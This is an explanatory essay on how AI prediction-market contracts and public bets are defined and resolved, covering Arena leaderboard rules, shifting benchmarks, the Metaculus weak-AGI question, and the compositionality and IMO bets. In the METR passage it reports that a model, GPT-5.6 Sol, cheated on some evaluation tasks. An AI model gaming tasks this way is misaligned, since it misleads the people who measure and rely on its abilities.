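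The settings may have produced different leaders in August 2025. OpenAI's new GPT-5 took first place across all the Arena's categories, according to *Worth Knowing*, a newsletter from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. At some point traders thought OpenAI would probably stay there, since Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* lists a No position at 26.8 cents, which implies about 73 cents for Yes. But the contract, which had the control off, paid on Google. The case is suggestive at best, because CSET doesn't say which setting it used and the lead could have changed in the second half of the month.

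### Ranks, ties and clocks

The contracts also differ in how they pick the winner from the table.

| Contract | Style control | Ordered by | If models tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket "best", October 2025 | Off | Score | First company in alphabetical order |
| Polymarket "top", October 2025 | On | Score | First company in alphabetical order |
| Polymarket "top", June 2026 | On | Rank | Unrounded score, then alphabetical order |
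| Polymarket "best", end of 2026 | Off | Rank | Unrounded score, then alphabetical order |
| Kalshi, on single models | Not mentioned in the terms | Rank | Score, then number of votes, then earlier release |
| Robinhood, weekly, June 2026 | Off | Rank | Score, then number of votes, then earlier release |

Polymarket switched from score to rank in some markets before others. In June 2026, it used rank in markets with style control on, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has top AI model end of June? (Style Control On)*, but still used score in those with style control off, according to Accrue's *Will Company F have the best AI model*.

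The change hardly ever affects the result. The Arena gives each score a range to reflect its margin of error. Under its long-standing definition, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose ranges lie entirely above its own. No range can lie entirely above that of the highest-scoring model, so that model always ranks first. Other models may share that rank, but the tie then goes to the higher score. The new wording matters only if two models show the same rounded score, because their unrounded scores are now compared before alphabetical order is used.

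Breaking ties alphabetically is an odd way to choose the best AI, since it favours Anthropic over Google and Google over xAI. In contracts on single models, it can also decide between two versions of the same product. Under the rules on Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17? (Style Control Off)*, "claude-opus-4-6" would beat "claude-opus-4-6-thinking" in a tie because its name is shorter. Traders gave the thinking version a 95% chance and the plain version less than 1%, so someone who believed that Opus 4.6 was the best model still had to pick the right version. Polymarket avoided tiebreakers in its contracts on Accrue's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?* by counting a shared first place as Yes.

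Polymarket checks the leaderboard at noon Eastern time, while Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* terms set the check at 10:00. If the Arena published an update at 11:00, the two exchanges could pay out on different companies on the same day. Kalshi also ignores any revision the Arena makes after the contract expires. Traders on Robinhood had to notice an instruction on *Best AI this week* to tick a box labelled "Remove Style Control" before reading the table.

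The leaderboard's name has changed too. Kalshi's terms use "LMSYS Chatbot Arena", later contracts cite lmarena.ai, and the rules on Orrery's *Will SpaceXAI have the best AI model at the end of August* cite arena.ai. Those rules also specify "Adjustments: None". If the site becomes permanently unavailable, most of Polymarket's contracts will resolve from "another resolution source", which the rules don't name, but the contract on reaching a stated score will resolve to No.

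A contract also needs a rule for winners that its author didn't foresee. In its weekly market on Accrue's *Best AI model on May 8? (Style Control Off)*, Polymarket counted every unlisted model as "Other". Kalshi's market on which company will lead the LiveBench benchmark's coding average on 31 December 2026 has no such option. If an unlisted company comes first, all nine contracts pay nothing, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

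A company without a contract could win. Abacus.AI, which had no contract, was fifth in August with a model it had made by further training Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 82.47, ahead of Kimi K3 itself at 81.45 and three and a half points behind Claude Fable 5. A panel of eight forecasters put the chance of an unlisted winner at 9.5%. If the panel is right, fair prices for the nine contracts add up to 90.5 cents.

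### Whether companies can game the Arena

A company can privately test many versions of a model on the Arena and release the one that voters like best. Meta privately tested as many as 27 models there in a single month before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. One Llama 4 model, Maverick, then quickly rose to second place. Meta had tuned the experimental version on the leaderboard for conversation, and it differed from the version that people could download.

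Choosing among many versions helps a company in two ways. If all 27 were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of about 5 points, the luckiest would score about 10 points too high on average, which could easily decide first place. The Arena told critics on X that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. If that score comes from new votes cast after the release, the gain from luck disappears, but the company still benefits from having learned which style the Arena's voters prefer.

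Companies that put more models on the Arena, and whose models took part in more contests, also tended to score higher. This is weaker evidence, because a rich lab would probably build more and better models anyway.

Traders could also try to move the leaderboard themselves. If a model had won half of 10,000 contests against equally strong opponents, winning about 146 more would raise its score by 5 points. Someone with $10,000 at stake might think that worth the effort, though they would have to recognise the model from its anonymous answers and evade the site's checks. This calculation illustrates how small an attack might be and isn't evidence that anyone has tried one.

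This makes a contract's price less informative about which company has the most capable AI. It doesn't make the contract unfair in itself, because traders who expect Meta to submit a crowd-pleasing model can include that in the price.

### When the measure changes under an open question

Benchmarks with fixed tasks and correct answers don't depend on popularity, but their publishers still have to decide what counts as a success, how to run the model and what to do about errors. In 2026, such decisions changed several well-known results by enough to reverse the outcome of a bet.

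Manifold's question about R2 uses METR's 50% time horizon. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In June 2026, METR published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which differed in how they treated runs where the model cheated. The estimate was 11.3 hours with those runs counted as failures, 71 hours with them left out, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes.

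The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months. At that rate, the choice of scoring rule can shift the result by about 18 months of progress.

If two people had bet on whether METR would give GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of at least 24 hours, the bet would resolve No at 11.3 hours and Yes at either of the higher figures. With a threshold of 100 hours, only the highest figure would resolve it Yes. A judge might reasonably void the bet, since METR had warned in May that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. But if the bettors disagreed about how much work people could safely hand over to the model, a run in which it cheated should count as a failure.

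The set-up of a test can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the player must discover. People can solve all of them, while the best frontier model scored about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. In September the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores came from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it keeps in view. The lower score came from a standard harness that treats every company's model alike, and the higher score came from one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context.

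A bet that a model would score at least 85% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026, "as verified by the ARC Prize Foundation", would still be open to dispute, because the foundation gives two scores, 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on another. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models, which favours using that score if the argument is about whose model is better. Marcus and Brundage count what AI could do if somebody built the right system around it, so they would have more reason to accept 99.9%.

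On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of its mathematics benchmark, as part of correcting errors that had affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The new version has 43 problems, down from the original 50. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it.

A bet from 2025 that a model would reach 90% on Tier 4 by the end of 2026 resolves to Yes if the corrected set counts. If the bettors meant the original 50 problems, someone has to run Astra on those. An error in a problem may make the expected answer wrong, so that a correct solution is marked as incorrect. If six of the 50 had wrong answers, for example, a model that solved everything correctly would score 88%, and the person who bet on Yes would lose because of the errors. The corrected set measures mathematical ability more fairly, but it isn't the test the bettors agreed on, and removing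 seven problems could have made it easier.

Sometimes nobody repairs a faulty benchmark, and people stop trusting it. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects, and a model solves one if its fix passes the project's tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

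These figures change the meaning of a bet on whether a model will score 90%, which takes 450 successes. A model that solved all 418 other problems would still need to pass 32 of the 82 with faulty tests. It might do so by luck, since a faulty test may accept some correct solutions, or because it had memorized the solution the test expects. Read literally, the bet resolves to Yes as soon as the named source shows 90%, however the model got there. It resolves to No if the source stops testing new models before any reaches 90%, even if programming ability keeps improving. A judge who cares about the purpose of the bet would probably void it in either case.

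Kalshi's rule about late revisions wouldn't have helped with any of these bets, because it covers only changes made after a contract expires. A question's author has to decide in advance whether to freeze the test or accept its publisher's changes. Freezing it, by naming the version, harness and scoring rule, preserves the question's meaning, but the question may never get an answer because laboratories have little reason to run an outdated test. If the author accepts whatever version is current at the deadline, there will probably be a score, but it may measure something else. Freezing is impossible with LiveBench, which regularly rewrites its test questions to prevent models from memorising them.

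### "Weakly general AI" on Metaculus

Metaculus has a long-running question on when the first "weakly general" AI system will be publicly announced. To qualify, a single system has to pass four tests. The question's author chose these tests years before anyone could know which ones people would still care about.

| Requirement | State of the test in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, by convincing judges in a typed conversation that it is human | The Loebner contest last took place in 2019, but someone could hold a similar one |
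| Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which common sense determines what a pronoun refers to | The suggested set, Winogrande, is still available, but models may have seen it in training |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of an SAT from about 2015 to 2020, reading images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | The American college entrance exam has since moved from paper to computer, though old papers survive |
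| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play | The game still runs on emulators |

Only the contest no longer exists, and the wording allows a replacement. The limit on SAT exams in the training data is a bigger obstacle. Companies train their models on huge amounts of text from the web, which probably includes far more than ten SAT exams. A model could therefore answer every question correctly and still fail the condition, and outsiders can't inspect the training data to check. Someone might have to train a model specially to meet the condition, for no commercial benefit.

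A confident and credible statement by a system's developers would be enough in place of a full demonstration. But the statement would have to cover an old video game and a defunct contest, and developers have little reason to make one.

In the spring of 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the median forecast was around 2026. By 26 July 2026, it had moved to 23 August 2028, with about 1,800 forecasters taking part. The later date may not mean that they now expect slower progress.

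The median forecast date can move later even if forecasters learn nothing about AI. Suppose that in 2023 someone gave a 50% chance that the question would resolve before late July 2026, and a further 25% chance that it would resolve between then and late August 2028. When late July 2026 arrives without a resolution, she has to discard the first 50%. The next 25% is now half of what remains, so her median becomes late August 2028 even though her view of the speed of progress hasn't changed.

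A forecaster could reach the same date while being certain that an existing system could pass all four tests, if they saw only a 30% chance each year that anyone would prove it to Metaculus's satisfaction. The chance that the question is still open after t years would then be 0.7ᵗ, which falls to one half after 1.9 years. Counting from July 2026, the median would be about June 2028.

Slower expected progress is the least convincing of these explanations. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores come from different versions of the test, but the corrections can't account for most of the rise. People who saw such results would have had little reason to expect a model to take longer to pass a test of school mathematics. They might still have doubted that a model could learn *Montezuma's Revenge* quickly enough, since mathematical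 skill is weak evidence of that ability. But the passage of time and the obstacles to resolution can explain the later date even if people had no such doubt.

The median alone doesn't show how much each explanation contributes. Metaculus could find out more by adding a second question on whether the best model available on 1 January 2027 would pass the four tests if an independent group ran them and ignored the limit on training data. If forecasters gave that a 90% chance but kept their median for the original question in 2028, the resolution criteria would account for most of the delay. If they gave it a 20% chance, most of the delay would come from their doubts about what AI can do.

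## Whether winning a bet settles the argument behind it

The Metaculus question may stay open long after an AI could pass its tests. In other bets, both sides agree on who won but keep arguing, because the condition they bet on was narrower than their disagreement.

Suppose Ann wins a bet with Bob about what AI will be able to do. An observer who concludes that Bob's theory of AI is wrong relies on three premises:

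1. Ann met the terms of the bet.
2. The condition tracked the claim. In other words, an AI could meet it only by having the ability that Ann and Bob were arguing about.
3. Bob's theory ruled out AI having that ability by the deadline.

If all three premises are true, the conclusion follows. The records of two bets that ended in the summer of 2025 are detailed enough to check each one.

### Five scenes in three years

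In June 2022, OpenAI's new image generator, DALL·E 2, was bad at compositionality, the ability to combine parts correctly into a whole. If someone asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it could draw all three but tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut.

Scott Alexander expected a few months of research to fix such mistakes. Vitor, a reader of his blog, replied that the model failed because it had no internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a general AI. They bet $100. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, they agreed that Alexander would choose the best image generator available on 1 June 2025, and that they would use it to make ten images from each of five descriptions. Alexander would win if at least three descriptions each produced an image correct "in every particular".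 If they disagreed, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would decide.

The table shows how four models did over the three years.

| Scene | Imagen, September 2022, judged by Surge AI | DALL·E 3, January 2024, judged by Surge AI | Imagen 3, December 2024, judged by Alexander | GPT-4o, June 2025, judged by Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth | Fail | Fail (0 of 10 images) | Fail | Pass |
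| Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | Pass | Pass (9 of 10) | Pass | Pass |
| Digital art: a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on its tail | Evaluators split evenly | Fail (0 of 10) | Pass | Pass |
| 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick | Fail | Fail (0 of 10) | Fail | Pass |
| Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball | Fail | Pass (2 of 10) | Pass | Pass |

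In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander declared victory after judging that Google's Imagen had passed on three prompts, those with the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen wouldn't generate people, so he had asked for robots instead, and he accepted one as a farmer partly because it wore a hat. He took the result as evidence that larger models and ordinary progress were enough to improve compositionality, though he didn't claim that Imagen had mastered it.

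Alexander's readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings of AI output, asked ten of its evaluators to judge the pictures. Nine accepted the best cat. The ten split evenly on the llama, since some thought the supposed bell was a globe. None saw a farmer or thought the robot was inside a cathedral, and most of the basketballs looked orange. In a separate comparison, evaluators preferred DALL·E 2's pictures to Imagen's for two of the five scenes, although Alexander had scored DALL·E 2 at zero. Surge AI concluded that the bet should stay open. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait until 2025.

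Forecasters then bet on whether he would win early. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would win the bet that year "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction" (Chen ran Surge AI). The page shows a community forecast of 90% from 85 forecasters, but the question resolved No. Alexander mentions a forecast of 62% on "prediction markets", so he may have meant another site or an earlier date.

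The forecasters were closer to being right about the technology than this result suggests. When Surge AI repeated the test in January 2024, all 50 Midjourney images failed, but DALL·E 3 passed two scenes and came close on the fox. Surge AI showed the two best fox pictures to people who hadn't seen the description. In one, they saw a fox with red lipstick, but it was floating beside the astronaut. In the other, the astronaut was holding the fox, but they took the lipstick for a cherry or a tongue. A slightly more lenient judge would have passed one of these and ended the bet.

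By late 2024, people were reporting that Google's newer Imagen 3 could pass. Alexander counted three successes in one set of its pictures from December, which would have been enough. But he couldn't reach Chen to confirm this, so he let the bet run to its deadline.

On 1 June 2025 GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Alexander needed only three scenes, so he would have won even without the basketball. The first premise therefore holds for the 2025 result, though it was false when Alexander first claimed to have won.

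### What the five scenes measured

Gary Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but disagreed about what the win showed. Alexander had opened his victory post by saying he'd bet that AI would "master image compositionality". In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus called this a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone proves a modest claim and then acts as if they had proved a much bolder one. Here the modest claim was that a model could draw certain scenes, and the bolder one was that models could now combine parts into wholes in general.

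Marcus's main reason was that the five descriptions had been public for three years. They could have entered the models' training data, and a company can fix any known weakness by training on examples made for that purpose. He also reported finding half a dozen failures in less than an hour. For example, he asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In one picture, the person had both arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had a wheel.

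Marcus had not changed his standard. He had told Alexander in June 2022 that succeeding on specific strings of words mattered less than solving the general problem, and he had stayed out of the bet because he thought it was "a stupid bet".

The terms were in fact easier to meet than they look. Suppose a model draws each scene correctly in only 7% of its attempts, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten images is correct is

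1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%,

and the chance of succeeding on three or more of the five scenes is then about 53%. A model that nearly always got the scenes wrong could therefore have been a slight favourite to win the bet for Alexander. GPT-4o did far better than the terms required, since it needed only one attempt at each scene. This is better evidence for Alexander's view than the win itself.

Memorization is a weaker explanation of that result than Marcus suggests. The descriptions had been public for a year and a half when DALL·E 3 failed on the llama and the raven in all twenty attempts, so publication alone hadn't been enough for a model to draw the scenes. Marcus also found that GPT-4o could draw a new scene about as complicated as Alexander's, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. It is only one picture, but a model that had merely memorized five scenes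 shouldn't be able to draw it.

Marcus argues that GPT-4o does well on descriptions people have already discussed and worse on new ones, which would suggest memorization. But his stage scene was also much harder than the old scenes, with five characters and several unusual body parts, so the model may have failed because the scene was difficult and not because it was new. Alexander and Vitor could have separated these explanations by asking Gwern to write new descriptions on the day of the test that were about as hard as the old ones, such as a llama with a key in its mouth and a raven wearing lipstick. If GPT-4o had drawn the old scenes but not these, Marcus would have had a much stronger case.

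In the post that Marcus criticized, Alexander had reported a prompt that GPT-4o failed. He asked for a fox wearing lipstick, holding a red basketball under one arm and reading a newspaper with a given headline, with a raven on its shoulder carrying a key in its mouth. GPT-4o couldn't get every detail right. Alexander compared this failure to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once. He expected models to succeed when they could plan a picture, draw part of it and check it against the request, but admitted he couldn't prove this.

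He fitted both results into a broader argument that AI systems progress from matching shallow patterns to matching deeper ones. In his view, people call it "real understanding" when the patterns are as deep as those humans can match. He argued that critics keep naming tasks they say require real understanding, which AI then does through better pattern-matching.

Alexander and Marcus agreed on most of the facts, including that GPT-4o could draw the five scenes but failed on more complicated ones. Alexander thought better planning would remove the remaining failures, while Marcus thought they came from limits inherent in large language models. The bet couldn't settle which explanation was right, because both are consistent with a model drawing five fairly simple scenes.

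The result does count against Vitor, who accepted the five scenes as a test of his claim. If drawing them correctly was as hard as building a general AI, a model well short of general AI shouldn't have managed it. Vitor could answer that GPT-4o hadn't "truly" solved the problem, but he would then have to explain why he agreed to a test that a model could pass without solving it.

Other commenters in 2022 thought that getting such a scene exactly right would require an entirely new paradigm beyond language models. The terms didn't test this, because the bet was judged on the best image generator, whatever its design. If someone had invented a new paradigm in 2024 and used it to draw the five scenes, Alexander would have won his $100 even though these commenters had been right that one was needed.

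Marcus offered Alexander a new bet, predicting that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. This would test his theory more directly, but the bet would have to define "easy". If a model drew 99% of new scenes correctly, someone who tried 100 of them would find at least one failure about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Marcus could then win against a model that most people would call excellent. A fairer version would specify how hard the scenes can be and what share of them the model must get right.

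### A gold medal that both men thought unlikely

In late 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, forecast whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. The IMO is a contest for high-school students, and neither man put money on the outcome.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and said that a silver or bronze medal wouldn't surprise him.

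Christiano and Yudkowsky's underlying disagreement was about how suddenly AI would transform the world. Christiano expected fairly continuous progress, in which people invest heavily in important technologies and each innovation adds a little. Yudkowsky thought the future was much harder to predict and expected more abrupt changes. In a discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger questioned one basis for views like Christiano's, the idea that innovations almost always have a low impact. Bensinger pointed out that whether an algorithm exists that could match human scientists without enormous computing power is a fact about the physical world, and he didn't see why a history of small innovations should make such an algorithm less likely to exist.

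A mathematics contest is a strange way to test these theories, and the two men chose it only after failing to find anything better. Yudkowsky named events that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right, such as the world economy doubling over four years before AI ended the world. Christiano gave a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. But Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet until the world was about to end, so neither man found it attractive.

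Christiano warned in advance that the Olympiad forecast was mostly "a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in. Automated theorem proving had no clear trend to extrapolate and had attracted little investment, so a surprise there would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded, well-funded fields. He nevertheless said a gold medal might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, a large change for a test he considered so indirect. He said he would change his mind less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems.

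### Built before the contest, or available before it

The forecasts borrowed most of their conditions from the IMO Grand Challenge, a challenge to build an AI that could win gold. Its organizers also required the AI to be open source before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make a forecast fail even if the technology existed. He restated his forecast as a more than 16% chance that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano required the AI to be built before the contest, but it didn't have to be public.

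The difference between "by the end of 2025" and "before the 2025 contest" later mattered to traders. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve Yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. People traded about five million mana on it. In the comments on a copy of that market, one trader argued that a new model should count if it scored gold on the 2024 problems without having seen them in training. Another, Eric Neyman, replied that such a model hadn't been built before the 2024 contest. Christiano agreed with Neyman and said he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

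Shortly before that contest, he explained when he would concede. He would count an AI as "built" once its software was written, the computers existed and someone had chosen the settings for the attempt. The company couldn't adjust the system after seeing the problems, and the AI had to finish each day's problems within four and a half hours. But he would accept the company's own grading if it looked defensible, and he would trust its word that it hadn't adjusted the system if it made the attempt within a week of the contest.

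He also ruled out making a hundred attempts and reporting only the best one. If each attempt had a 2% chance of a gold medal, at least one of a hundred independent attempts would succeed about 87% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). But his rules let a hundred companies make one attempt each, which gives the same chance of at least one gold. He evidently wanted to know whether anyone had built a capable system, but if enough companies had tried, one could have won gold by luck.

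Christiano would have given attempts made later in 2025 a 10% chance instead of 8%. He wrote that if Yudkowsky claimed victory because of one of them, "we just weren't predicting the same event."

OpenAI announced a gold-medal score on 19 July 2025, and Google announced the same score two days later (Willison, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, 2025). Both models solved the first five problems and missed the sixth, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. The contest's graders marked Google's solutions, while three former medallists marked OpenAI's.

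The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), warned against simple comparisons of AI results on the International Mathematical Olympiad. He argued that a student who might not win even a bronze medal under normal conditions could reliably win gold if given several days per problem, hints from the team leader, or teammates who also tried each problem, with the leader submitting only the best answer. He added that a team that failed could withdraw without telling anyone. He declined to comment on results from companies that hadn't disclosed their methods in advance.

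Christiano's conditions covered several of these possibilities, including extra time and selective reporting, though he had to rely partly on what the companies said. Official grading of Google's result removed most of the doubt about the score. The Manifold market stood at 45% just before the contest, rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and resolved Yes when Christiano confirmed the result. It didn't also need confirmation from Yudkowsky.

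Other questions about the same contest came out differently. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved No on 29 July, because it required that at least some outsiders had access to the model beforehand. Polymarket's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* was a bet on whether "any AI" would get a gold medal by the end of the year, but its resolution sources were the IMO Grand Challenge and a separate prize for AI mathematics. Yes cost 0.1 cents in late trading, so traders evidently expected the criteria to exclude Google's and OpenAI's medals.

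In 2021, Yudkowsky foresaw this kind of result. Someone who shared his belief about the technology and bought Yes on Polymarket was right about AI but stood to lose their money. The first premise therefore holds for the forecast that he and Christiano made, but a small change to the wording would have reversed the outcome.

### An easy year for mathematics

A gold medal is an imperfect measure of mathematical ability because the problems change every year. A former contestant pointed this out under Christiano's post in 2022. He argued that specialized software might have scored 35 points in the 2015 contest by solving the five easiest problems mechanically, without coming close to solving the sixth. Christiano accepted much of this. He thought an AI with four chances would probably get one fairly easy contest, and that this possibility accounted for most of his 8%.

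In 2025 he estimated that an AI with only the more mechanical skills could win gold in 10% to 20% of years. If such a system had existed for all four contests, its chance of winning at least one gold would have been 34% (1 − 0.9⁴) to 59% (1 − 0.8⁴). So the forecast was partly about which problems the organizers would choose.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems AI models solved at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved before. The contest therefore had almost no problems in the range of difficulty where a new ability would have shown. Over 15% of human contestants solved the third problem, a higher share than for any third problem in the previous ten years.

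*OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) quotes a forecast Greg Burnham made before the contest. He gave a 70% chance that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's specialized theorem prover, would win gold, almost entirely because the problems might suit its existing skills. He thought such a medal would make headlines without showing much progress.

But the winning systems were language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, and Burnham said he hadn't expected language models to improve at proofs so soon. The more interesting surprise was therefore how the models won, which the forecast didn't cover. A gold medal for AlphaProof would have settled the forecast in the same way. The second premise is weak here, because an AI could win gold without much of the creative ability that Christiano doubted, and the real advance in language models could have happened in a year when a harder exam kept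 them from gold.

His forecast about the hardest problem reflected his doubts more closely, and it held up. He had written that ad hoc problems, which don't yield to standard methods, seemed very hard for machines. The unsolved sixth problem was a hard combinatorics problem. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* calls the overall outcome "not super clear cut" for this reason.

The third premise fails for the medal. Christiano had given a gold medal an 8% chance, so his theory didn't rule it out. Yudkowsky had given it 16%, so he didn't expect it either, and his theory hardly predicted it. Christiano explained in 2025 that he had first overestimated how hard the problems were and then kept his number low partly for consistency. He also said that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. That is surprising, but if a theory allows for a range of outcomes,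 some should fall near the edge of that range.

Some of what happened resembles Christiano's picture of the future. Google's score rose from 28 points in 2024 to 35 in 2025, a gain of one problem, and two competing companies reached the same score within days of each other. This looks more like steady progress in a crowded field than a sudden jump by one laboratory. But an OpenAI researcher said that the result depended on recently developed techniques and had surprised many of his colleagues. Neither observation settles how suddenly AI will transform the world, and Yudkowsky's win on the medal forecast didn't depend on either. One reader who followed the exchange to its end wrote that he had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

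## What odds and prices say about belief

The probability implied by a bet's odds can be far from either bettor's own estimate. Remmelt bet $5,000 that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026, and a man named Marcus (not Gary Marcus) bet $25,000 that it wouldn't. Those stakes imply a 16.7% chance of a crash (5,000 ÷ 30,000), but Remmelt put the chance at about 25% and Marcus put it at about 4%.

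They count it as a crash if at least two of these three things happen:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter from the third of 2025 to the last of 2026.

By his own estimate, Remmelt could expect to gain 0.25 × $25,000 − 0.75 × $5,000 = $2,500, while his opponent, by his, could expect to gain 0.96 × $5,000 − 0.04 × $25,000 = $3,800. Both would still have expected a profit if Remmelt had staked any amount from about $1,050 to $8,300 against the same $25,000, so the odds they agreed on depended partly on bargaining. As with the growth bet, an outsider who knew only the stakes could have inferred only that one man put the probability above 16.7% and the other put it below.

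The outsider would have learned even less from an earlier offer. In *If there turns out not to be an AI crash*, Remmelt promised a taker $3,125 if no crash came and asked for proof that the taker had $25,000 in cash. If the taker stood to lose that whole sum, Remmelt would break even at a crash probability of 3,125 ÷ 28,125, or 11%. He later accepted worse odds, which showed that his probability was above 17%, but that lower bound is still well below the 25% he stated.

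The definition of a crash matters as much as the odds. Remmelt had considered defining it by a 40% slump in venture capital, a 30% slump in subscriptions or a vote. Manifold's *AI bubble pops in 2026?* resolves Yes if seven large technology stocks fall at least 20% from their peak and stay down, or if the Nasdaq-100 falls 15% and the financial press blames an AI bubble. At one point its traders gave this a 25% chance, which matches Remmelt's number. But share prices can fall by a fifth while revenue keeps growing, so someone could accept both Manifold's 25% and his opponent's 4% without contradiction.

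### Ten to one between Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage's bet on ten hard tasks is more lopsided. Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even (20,000 ÷ 22,000). Marcus needs only about 9%, so he could sensibly take the bet whether he was 10% or 99% sure that AI would fall short. Marcus and Brundage later added a warning that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and that readers shouldn't infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

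Even the 91% isn't a firm lower bound on Brundage's confidence, because both men have pledged to donate their sums whoever wins. Brundage will give away $20,000 even if he wins, though he will then choose the charity.

Suppose he would have given $20,000 to his favourite charity anyway, and that he thinks a dollar given to Marcus's charity does v times as much good as a dollar given to his own. If he wins, his charity gets the full $22,000. If he loses, Marcus's charity gets it. The bet is worthwhile for him if

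p × 22,000 + (1 − p) × v × 22,000 > 20,000.

If Brundage thinks money given to Marcus's charity is wasted (v = 0), he needs to be 91% sure. If he thinks it does half as much good, he needs to be only 82% sure, and at 80% as much good, 55%. He may well have been more than 91% sure, as the added note suggests, but the stakes alone don't prove it.

Other forecasters were far less confident. At one point, the 54 people who had entered forecasts on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* together gave Brundage a 17% chance. At that probability, a bettor on his side would expect to lose about $16,300.

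The 17% is compatible with high expectations of AI. On related questions, Metaculus forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030, and a 90% chance that it would be able to convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a checkable form. For Brundage to win, AI has to do eight tasks two years sooner, and a panel has to agree that it did. Forecasters may also have changed their minds as new models came out.

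### Doubts about the ruling

A trader on an exchange has to predict both the event and the decision about it. The price at which she breaks even is

price = P(event) × P(Yes | event) + P(no event) × P(Yes | no event).

The vertical bar means "given", so P(Yes | event) is the chance that the question resolves to Yes if the event happens.

Take a contract on whether a company will release its next flagship model by June, under the name everyone expects. The trader thinks there is an 80% chance that the flagship comes out in time. She fears a change of name, so she puts the chance that the release will count at 70%. She also allows a 2% chance that the contract pays out without a new flagship, perhaps because the judge accepts a minor update. The contract is then worth

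0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.564,

or about 56 cents. If the market price is 60 cents, she should sell, even though she thinks the event is 80% likely. Someone who saw only her sale would take her for a sceptic.

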